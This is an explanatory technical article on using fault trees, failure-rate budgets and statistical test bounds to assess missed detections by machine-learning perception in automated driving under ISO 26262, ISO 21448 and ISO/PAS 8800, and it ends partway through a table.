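# Fault tree analysis of machine-learning perception failures in automated driving

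## What are fault trees, and what do the two car safety standards ask for?

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an unwanted event in a technical system can happen and how likely it is. The analyst puts this event, called the top event, at the top of a diagram and traces it down through logic gates to basic events, such as a broken wire or a halted processor. The analyst gives each basic event a probability or a rate and does not break it down further. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the US Minuteman missile. It suits systems whose parts fail at measured rates.

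Learned detectors, which automated cars use to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, don't fit this description well. They are perception components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works and all the code runs as written. The international standard ISO 26262 covers electronics and software that malfunction, while a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

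The detector sits near the start of a chain of components. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser) produce raw signals, which perception software turns into a list of objects. Prediction software estimates where the objects will move, planning software chooses a path, and actuators steer and brake. An error early in the chain affects the later steps. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, for example, the planner cannot brake for them.

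### A small fault tree

The tree below is for a car with one camera and one radar, and its top event is "car does not brake for a pedestrian". The numbers are invented. Each is a probability per encounter, meaning one occasion on which the system must detect a pedestrian, however many camera frames it lasts. A single frame would be the wrong unit because missing a pedestrian for one frame seldom endangers anyone, while missing them for several frames in a row as the car approaches can lead to a collision.

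```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ B  brake actuator does not respond            1 × 10⁻⁷
   ├─ P  planning computer has halted               2 × 10⁻⁷
   └─ Neither sensor channel reports the pedestrian
      └─ AND
         ├─ R  radar channel misses the pedestrian  1 × 10⁻³
         └─ Camera channel misses the pedestrian
            └─ OR
               ├─ H  camera is dead                 1 × 10⁻⁶
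               └─ INHIBIT, while G holds
                  ├─ G  low sun shines into lens    2 × 10⁻²
                  └─ D  detector misses in glare    1 × 10⁻²
```

An OR gate passes a fault upward if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. An inhibit gate passes its input upward only while a stated condition holds. It is treated like an AND gate when calculating probabilities, but it lets the analyst show low sun as a condition rather than a component fault.

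The hardware numbers come from failure rates. If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and was last checked t hours ago, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. An actuator with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour and ten hours since its last self-test gives the 10⁻⁷ in the tree. The detector's number is a share of encounters, not a value calculated from a failure rate, and people disagree about whether a learned component should be given such a number at all.

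Writing "+" for OR and "·" for AND, and substituting from the top down, the tree becomes

B + P + R · (H + G · D) = B + P + R·H + R·G·D.

The four terms on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. A brake failure combined with a radar miss also causes it, but that combination is not minimal because the brake failure is enough by itself. Engineers usually look at the short cut sets before they look at any probabilities. Here B and P are each a cut set on their own, so the design has two single points of failure.

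If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. The sum over the cut sets is then 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁹ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 5.01 × 10⁻⁷, or about one failure in two million encounters. This sum double-counts encounters in which two cut sets occur together. Engineers call this the rare-event approximation and accept the error, which in this tree is less than one part in a million. The error grows when events are more common. If two independent conditions under an OR gate are each present 30% of the time, as weather and light conditions often are, the sum is 60% instead of the correct 51%.

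Wrongly assuming independence can cause a far larger error. Suppose the pedestrians that the camera channel misses in glare are also hard for the radar to detect, perhaps because parked vans partly hide many of them, and the radar misses one in ten of these pedestrians instead of one in a thousand. The probability of the last cut set then rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the top event becomes about forty times as likely. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) lists dependence between events among the method's weaknesses for automated vehicles, along with its restriction to events that either happen or do not and its treatment of the system as static.

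### ISO 26262: systems that malfunction

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or unintended behaviour of the system "with respect to its design intent". Koopman and Widen (2024), who set out these definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the quoted phrase relies on the assumption that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver stop watching the road, gives potholes as an example. If the system's definition doesn't say that the car must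 slow down for bad road surfaces, then driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no requirement to prevent it.

Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. For each hazard in each driving situation, the team grades severity (how badly people could be hurt, S1 to S3), exposure (how often the situation occurs, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm, C1 to C3). A table converts these grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how rigorous development must be. The result matches the sum of the three digits, with ten giving D, nine C, eight B and seven A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. A team could plausibly grade failure to brake for a pedestrian in town as S3 and E4. If an attentive driver would nearly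 always brake in time, controllability is C1 and the hazard gets ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D, though Koopman and Widen consider controllability an awkward concept for a vehicle without a driver. The standard also allows decomposition, in which a team splits a requirement across sufficiently independent channels with lower ASILs.

The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, which are physical failures of parts at unpredictable times. Engineers measure the rate of these faults in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. According to the chip maker Infineon, the rate at which random hardware failures violate a safety goal must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. For a single car, 10⁻⁸ per hour means one such failure in more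 than 11,000 years of continuous driving. Infineon also lists targets for how well the design copes with faults, including a score of at least 99% at ASIL D for single faults that could violate the safety goal directly. A fault tree suits the hourly target because the engineer can enter the failure rates of the parts at the bottom and compare the result at the top with the target.

The standard assigns no failure rate to systematic faults, such as coding errors or wrong specifications, which recur whenever the same circumstances recur. It addresses them through reviews, coding rules, tests and checks on software tools, all of which become stricter as the ASIL rises. An engineer can still include a software fault in the tree and see which cut sets contain it, but the standard gives no target rate for it.

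This scheme is hard to apply to learned detectors. Werling and colleagues argue that its most serious limit for automated driving is the assumption that developers will resolve every error they identify. They give the example of a requirement that the system detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, so sufficiently long testing will always reveal violations. Developers can make violations rarer but cannot eliminate them, and ISO 26262 makes no provision for errors that persist at a low rate, except for random hardware failures.

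### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, covers this other kind of hazard, which arises from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can cause hazardous behaviour without any fault. The standard acknowledges in its introduction that they could be regarded as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures. Its table of responsibilities assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448.

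An insufficiency causes harm only when a specific condition of the driving scenario activates it. ISO (2022) calls this a triggering condition. In its example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception software, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion. The first result is an output insufficiency, here a nonexistent vehicle in the object list. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, this makes the car behave hazardously.

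This model is close to a fault tree, because a triggering condition that activates an insufficiency can be drawn as an inhibit gate. ISO also distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. In the pedestrian tree, the camera detector's weakness in glare is multiple-point, because the hazard also requires the radar to miss the pedestrian.

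ISO 21448 has no counterpart to ISO 26262's figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Instead, the manufacturer chooses a risk acceptance criterion, the rate of harm below which it considers the remaining risk tolerable. This might be one accident per a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The manufacturer then sets validation targets, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to argue that it has met the criterion. For highly automated cars, the standard suggests breaking the vehicle-level criterion down into performance figures for components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this.

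ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems*, number as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers change the system or restrict its use to address the known ones, and search for the unknown ones. This distinction matters for fault trees because a triggering condition that nobody has thought of has no branch in the tree, so it adds nothing to the computed probability, however often cars encounter it.

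The standard on safety of the intended functionality allows engineers to use fault trees but does not require them. Dai writes that it prescribes no specific tools or quantitative methods. Adee, in a thesis on highly automated driving, notes that it refers to traditional analyses, including fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from each possible failure and follows its consequences upward. Annex B, on scenario and system analyses, is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but is not binding. In the public draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), that annex spends about ten pages on examples of adapting safety analyses to find triggering conditions and insufficiencies. A separate part covers system-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe control actions. ISO 26262 gives fault trees firmer support.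 VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, counts both deductive methods, which trace a failure back to its causes as fault trees do, and inductive methods among the safety analyses that ISO 26262 specifies.

Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode, from California's reports for 2021. Functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers, caused five times as many disengagements as system faults did. The ratio is rough because companies describe their disengagements in very different detail, but only a large amount of misclassification would reverse it. It may not hold for crashes.

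### ISO/PAS 8800 and the state of the standards in late 2026

In December 2024 ISO published a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so for these components it spans both older standards. According to ISO's summary, it gives guidance on deriving safety requirements, data quality and completeness, architectural measures against failures, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular techniques such as deep neural networks. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes somebody has already translated the vehicle-level risk criterion into error rates for the AI component, a step the older standards leave open.

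All three documents are under revision. Drafts for the third edition of ISO 26262 went to ballot on 14 October 2026, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes. The Part 8 ballot was set for twelve weeks. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027. The scope of the Part 8 draft excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the current division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 will probably remain. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, and study of a working draft for the second edition began in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800, and in October it registered the first parts of a full standard, ISO 8800: ISO's *Road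 Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on vocabulary and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

### Why the driver matters

How much a missed detection counts depends on who else is watching the road. ISO 21448 takes over the usual six levels of driving automation from the engineering association SAE:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Operational design domain |
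|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

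Up to Level 2, the two standards fit together fairly well. Werling and colleagues show this with a lane-keeping system. A violent steering movement would overwhelm any driver and requires an ASIL D safeguard, but a simple limit on steering force provides one without complex perception. The remaining failure is a gentle drift out of the lane, which the driver can correct. A rate of perhaps one such failure every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate that rate in road tests. In a fault tree, the driver's failure to brake is another input to an AND gate, because a collision requires that neither the car nor the driver brakes. If drivers failed to step in one time in a hundred, the 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the pedestrian tree would become 5 × 10⁻⁹. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but drivers who trust a system may watch the road less. ISO 21448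 gives the example of a Level 2 driver who falls asleep.

From Level 3 upward, the AND gate no longer has an input for the driver. A Level 3 user may attend to something else until the system asks them to take over. This works for many hardware faults, because self-tests can detect a problem such as a dead camera and trigger the request. A missed pedestrian triggers no request, because the object list looks the same as it would if the pedestrian weren't there. Werling and colleagues conclude that without the driver, every component that detects or reacts to a dangerous situation carries a high safety load, especially perception. A simple mechanism like the steering limiter can stop a car from braking too hard for no reason, but no such mechanism can make up for a missed pedestrian, because the car has to detect a pedestrian to brake for one.

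## What counts as a failure of a learned detector, and what rate is it given?

The pedestrian tree gave the camera's detector a one in a hundred chance of missing a pedestrian in glare. That figure has no meaning until the analyst says what a miss is. A detector produces a new list of objects many times a second, and an analyst could count any of these events as its failure:

- The detector leaves a pedestrian out of a single frame.
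- The car loses the pedestrian's track, the record that links detections across frames and gives an estimate of speed and direction.
- The detector reports the pedestrian, but too late for the car to stop.
- The detector reports an object that does not exist.

Missing an object in a single frame is seldom dangerous, but detecting it too late can be fatal, even though a test that scores images one by one counts the late detection as a success. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop, so a detector that first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres has failed. A false object makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is a different top event and needs its own tree. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes work by Berk and colleagues that uses one perception failure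 rate and discusses both missed and false objects under it. For a fault tree, the analyst would have to split such a rate into one for missed objects and one for false objects.

For the braking tree, the useful event is a missed detection, in which the detector does not report a relevant object in time for the car to react safely. This includes late reports, as well as lost tracks and runs of missed frames if they last long enough to matter. Such runs are common. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, trained a standard lidar detector on part of a public driving dataset and measured its misses on the rest. The average miss lasted between a handful of frames and about 50. An analyst who treats frames as independent will therefore badly underestimate how often a detector misses someone for several seconds.

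### Why a fixed network has a failure probability

Once a detector has stopped learning, it gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so if it misses a pedestrian in that image once, it always will. In this respect its errors are systematic, like coding errors, and giving them a probability may seem odd.

The randomness comes from the scenes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the failure probability of a network f as

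P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is how often each input occurs in use, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network fixes the ones and zeros, and the world supplies the weights.

The failure rate therefore depends on both the detector and its operating conditions. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in glare and one in 10,000 otherwise. If 2% of encounters happen in glare, it misses about 3 in 10,000 overall. If the manufacturer sells the car somewhere with glare in 10% of encounters, the same software misses about 11 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the same point about ordinary programs, and added that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.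 Pai notes that the probability can also drift over the years as the inputs change.

### The dispute over failure rates for software

Engineers were arguing about software failure rates long before cars had neural networks. Both sides accept that software does not wear out, but they disagree about whether it makes sense to treat its failures as random and, if it does, what anyone can prove about them.

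Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept the idea of a rate. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, they argue, but the inputs arrive at random, so the errors do too. If it fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

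They object that nobody can test for the failure rates required in aviation. A program that handles ten inputs a second, and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, must fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure. Testing takes less time if the system seldom has to act. With one input a month, and a tenth of a second to test each, the average wait falls to 16 days. Pedestrian encounters are closer to these rare inputs than to a constant stream, but a realistic test of one takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

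In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of a risk analysis uses them, but they agreed about the limits. In test data from one command and control system, the testers needed almost twelve times as much running time to improve the program's reliability by a factor of less than four, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first.

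Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against modelling most software as a Bernoulli process, in which every run has the same chance of success. One counterexample is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. Another is a counter that works on every run until it overflows on the 65,536th. They point out that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not let engineers infer a failure rate from the rigour of development. They would rely on better requirements and on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements. They accept that the model may suit software that keeps no memory of earlier runs, such as a simple interlock.

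Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, since the tester should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. They also give a case where the method worked. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software of the primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor met its requirement to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the counterexamples violate the conditions for using the model.

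The case for assigning a failure rate is stronger for a learned detector than for ordinary code. Developers can fix a leap-year bug once they find it, so there is little point in estimating how often it would cause a failure. A detector's misses are scattered over many ordinary scenes, and its developers cannot fix them one at a time. The misses are also common enough that engineers can estimate their rate from a sample of encounters, with a confidence bound that depends on the sample size. A network that processes each image separately has no memory, which brings it close to the exception that Daniels and Tudor allow, though the tracking software that processes its output does have memory. Formal proof cannot replace the estimate, because nobody has a precise specification of which patterns of pixels are pedestrians.

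A measured failure rate holds only for the version of the network that was tested, so a retrained network needs new evidence. The rate also holds only while the mix of scenes on the road stays the same. Sampling can support a rate such as one miss in 1,000 or 10,000 encounters far more easily than the much lower rates that aviation requires.

### From misses per encounter to harm per hour

A risk acceptance criterion usually applies per hour of driving, and a detector's miss probability per encounter. For hazards that come and go quickly, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the conversion is

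harm per hour = encounters per hour × P(missed detection) × P(collision if missed) × P(injury if collision).

Suppose such an encounter happens every 20 hours, the detector misses one in 10,000, half of the misses lead to a collision, and a tenth of the collisions injure someone. The injury rate is then 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one injury every four million hours.

Some functions have no separate encounters. A lane detector works all the time, and its failures in heavy rain have a rate per hour of rain. Here the conversion is

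harm per hour = share of time in the condition × failures per hour in it × P(collision if failure) × P(injury if collision).

If a car spends 5% of its time in heavy rain, loses the lane once in 1,000 hours of rain, and the last two probabilities are both 0.1, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A common mistake is to multiply a share of time by a probability per encounter. Neither is a rate, so their product cannot be a number of injuries per hour.

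The ISO 26262 hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies to violations of a safety goal, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so neither result is directly comparable with it. The corresponding figure in the pedestrian example is the rate of missed encounters, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The factors also have to describe the same kind of event. Popov and colleagues (2022) used drone recordings of German motorways and counted a hazard whenever a collision was less than five seconds away, under cautious assumptions about how the two cars might brake or accelerate. That gave 197 hazards an hour. They assumed that the detector misses one hazard in 10,000 and that one in 10,000 of the missed hazards ends in an accident. Over 9,100 hours, 197.4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 9,100 gives 0.018, which agrees with the "almost 2%" from their full model. Their hazards are about 4,000 times as frequent as the pedestrian encounters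 above, and far milder. If their accident probability of one in 10,000 were replaced with the 0.5 from the pedestrian example, the result would be a crash every hundred hours.

### Four ways to fill in the basic event

Some analysts give a learned detector at the bottom of the tree no failure probability and set only requirements for its development. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, do this for five weaknesses of perception networks, among them poor generalisation to new scenes and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They assign each weakness a hazard, grades for severity, exposure and controllability, an ASIL and a safety goal, such as reliable detection in previously unseen scenarios, but no failure probability. Developers can use this to decide where to put their effort, but nobody can calculate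 the probability of the top event from it. An ASIL isn't a substitute for a miss rate either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that needs only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 and can still miss objects on the road.

A pessimistic analyst sets the detector's failure probability to 1. In the pedestrian tree, this means the camera's detector always misses in glare. The probability of the top event rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, about forty times as high, and the design now depends on the radar whenever the sun is low. This is a useful check on a system with a second safeguard, but it stops being useful if the analyst does the same to every learned component. With the radar's failure probability also set to 1, the probability of the top event is 2%, which is just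 how often low sun shines into the lens.

The third practice is to assign the detector a failure budget based on the limit for the top event. Suppose the top event may occur in at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, and the other cut sets account for 3.01 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the remainder by the joint probability of low sun and a radar miss gives the detector a limit of about one miss per 200 encounters in glare. A budget can also start from a limit on harm per hour, by applying the conversion in reverse. If the pedestrian scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, the whole system may miss at most one encounter in 250,000.

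Several groups have tried to supply the decomposition method that ISO 21448 lacks. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, seek consistent terms and a well-defined way to decompose risk when the acceptance criterion is a number. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, derive perception requirements from the criterion in two steps. They first set requirements for the whole perception system, using a model of collision severity to limit errors in an object's state, such as its position or speed, and a Bayesian model to limit errors about whether the object exists. They then divide the requirement among the components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution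 over all the orders in which the team could assemble. This rule suits sensors with overlapping abilities because what each sensor adds depends on which others are already present. BMW also worked from a risk budget for its first Level 3 system.

The fourth practice is to enter an estimate of the detector's actual performance, taken from simulation or from recorded drives in which people have labelled the objects. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, degraded the simulated sensor data of a car in a scenario with a top speed of 80 km/h. The car never behaved hazardously when sensor visibility was 45 metres or more, but it did so in 66% of cases at 30 metres and in all cases at 20 metres. To calculate the risk, they also needed the probability of each level of visibility. The values they used fall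 by the same factor at every step, so they look like a mathematical assumption rather than a weather record, which would make the risk estimate less reliable.

A fault tree needs both a budgeted failure rate, which is a requirement, and an estimate of the actual rate. If the analyst treats the budget as a measured rate, the top event will always come out acceptable, because the analyst chose the budget to make it so. The pedestrian tree had a budget of one miss in 200 and an assumed performance of one in 100, and only comparing the two shows that the design fails.

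### A learned sign detector in an aircraft's fault tree

Pai translates a failure-rate budget into test scores for a network. The example system warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in each image from a forward camera, and a further step confirms the sign once enough images contain it. The pilot's own lookout remains the main safeguard, so a failed alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

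Dmitriev and colleagues published a fault tree for an earlier version of this system in 2024, and Pai corrects it. They had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can fail to appear while every unit is switched on and available. Pai therefore classes a missing alert as a malfunction, alongside an alert for a sign that isn't there. In outline, the revised tree is:

```
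Restricted-area alert malfunctions            ≤ 10⁻³ per flight hour
└─ OR
   ├─ Warning system's indication malfunctions
   ├─ Other random hardware failure
   └─ Braking controller malfunctions
      └─ Learned sign detector malfunctions   ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation
         (confirms a false sign, or fails to confirm a real one)
```

Pai's fault tree gives the learned detector a failure probability but leaves out logic errors in the conventional software. The omission follows recommended practice in aviation, which admits only hardware failures as basic events. Pai acknowledges that including the detector departs from this practice and justifies the departure with the definition of failure probability given above.

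The budget for missed signs comes from the earlier assessment. It starts at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and is halved on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. The aircraft's stopping distance limits how long the detector has. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector must work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or a little over a second, in which the network processes 12 images.

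Pai requires at least six detections among the 12 images to confirm a sign, so seven misses make the system fail. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which by the same formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one, a score that machine-learning engineers call recall. Pai adds a limit of 18.7% on the share of misses within a sequence, and calculates that the test needs at least 26,393 independent images to keep the measured error close enough to the true one. The earlier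 assessment had required only five detections and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19. In Pai's model, a threshold of five allows no more than about 0.177.

A budget of one failure in 5,000 has thus become a tolerance of one miss in ten images, and nearly all of that relaxation comes from the assumption of independence. Pai concedes that the assumption is false, since successive images of the same sign are much alike. The defence is that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on real sequences, including the requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole sequence. This defence holds only if engineers do test whole sequences. For example, a network might find the sign in every image on nine approaches out of ten, and in no image on the tenth because that sign is dirty. Its recall would be 90%, but it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.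 The analysis also assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it leaves false alarms for later work. Pai says this makes the present requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### The same miss in different driving states

A single miss probability for a whole journey can hide where the danger lies. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), by Popov, Strigini and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, and Intel, extends the 2022 motorway model to show this. It uses a state model instead of a fault tree, with a simulated car that moves between eight states at random times. Each state specifies whether the car is on open road or at an intersection, above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and braking or not braking. Braking means that a hazard is present. In each of the four braking states, the car may detect the hazard at once, detect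 it late or overlook it. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious and one below as minor. The rates at which the car changes state come from recordings of human drivers.

In the first study, the planning software is perfect and the detector misses one hazard in 1,000, but only in one braking state at a time. Misses during fast driving on open road cause the most serious accidents, followed by misses during fast driving at intersections. At low speed, misses at intersections do more damage than those on open road. If the detector can miss hazards in all four states, the probability within 9,100 hours is 10⁻³ for a serious accident and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for a minor one. Both probabilities fall about tenfold if the detector misses one hazard in 10,000.

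Part of the reason must be how often each situation arises. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking on open road, but only two direct changes of that kind within an intersection. The group would first improve detection in fast driving on open road, perhaps with a separate perception channel for each state. The equivalent in a fault tree is a separate basic event for each driving state, with its own miss probability and frequency.

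Their other main result, that planning software caused more accidents than the detector, is less secure. The planner failed on correctly detected hazards at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, but it has to respond to almost every hazard, whereas a missed hazard in this model usually ends without an accident. With a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 1.2%. However, the group had no data on how often a late detection leads to a crash and had to try a range of values. They also call their miss probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ very optimistic.

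The 2022 model also gave the same accident probability for average miss durations from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, because it assigns each overlooked hazard a fixed chance of ending in an accident, however long the miss lasts. On a real road, the duration can determine whether the car stops in time. At 100 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in 0.8 seconds and 89 metres in 3.2 seconds.

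## How much can a finite test show about rare missed detections?

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of finding every pedestrian in a test of 1,000 encounters. The miss probability could therefore be well above zero even if a test finds no misses. The usual way to set an upper bound on it is to find how high it could be before a test with no misses would be surprising.

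If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996 before rounding. After 1,000 clean encounters the bound is 0.3%.

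If the detector missed k pedestrians, the exact bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

For large n this comes to about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two.

The pedestrian tree gave the whole car a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Confirming that figure directly would take about six million encounters without a failure, or 120 million hours of driving if a pedestrian steps into the road every 20 hours, as in the earlier example. The basic events are much easier to test. Showing that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100 in glare, for example, takes only 299 encounters in glare without a miss. Breaking the top event down into basic events can therefore save a great deal of testing, provided that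 the tree combines them correctly.

A detector that misses exactly one pedestrian in 100 would pass even the smaller test only 5% of the time, and one that misses one in 1,000 would still fail it about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer therefore needs a detector whose miss rate is well below the bound it hopes to claim.

ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of an emergency braking system that must not brake without cause. The car has to cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without a hazardous event, where A is the acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted chance that a system with a higher rate passes by luck. The standard doesn't prescribe a value for α. Its example uses a confidence (1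 − α) of roughly two in three, and raising this to 95% would almost triple the distance.

### Bayesian estimates and what they assume

A 95% bound means that if the true miss probability were above the bound, the test would produce a result this good at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the miss probability has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. That claim requires a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believed about the miss probability before the test.

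Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of misses in n encounters. They illustrate this common Bayesian estimate with an invented test of 1,000 re-enacted encounters. The estimate assumes a uniform prior, under which every miss probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test, so it starts at one half. Updating the prior with the test data gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, whose mean is the estimate.

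| Misses in 1,000 encounters | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.47% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.63% | 0.30% |

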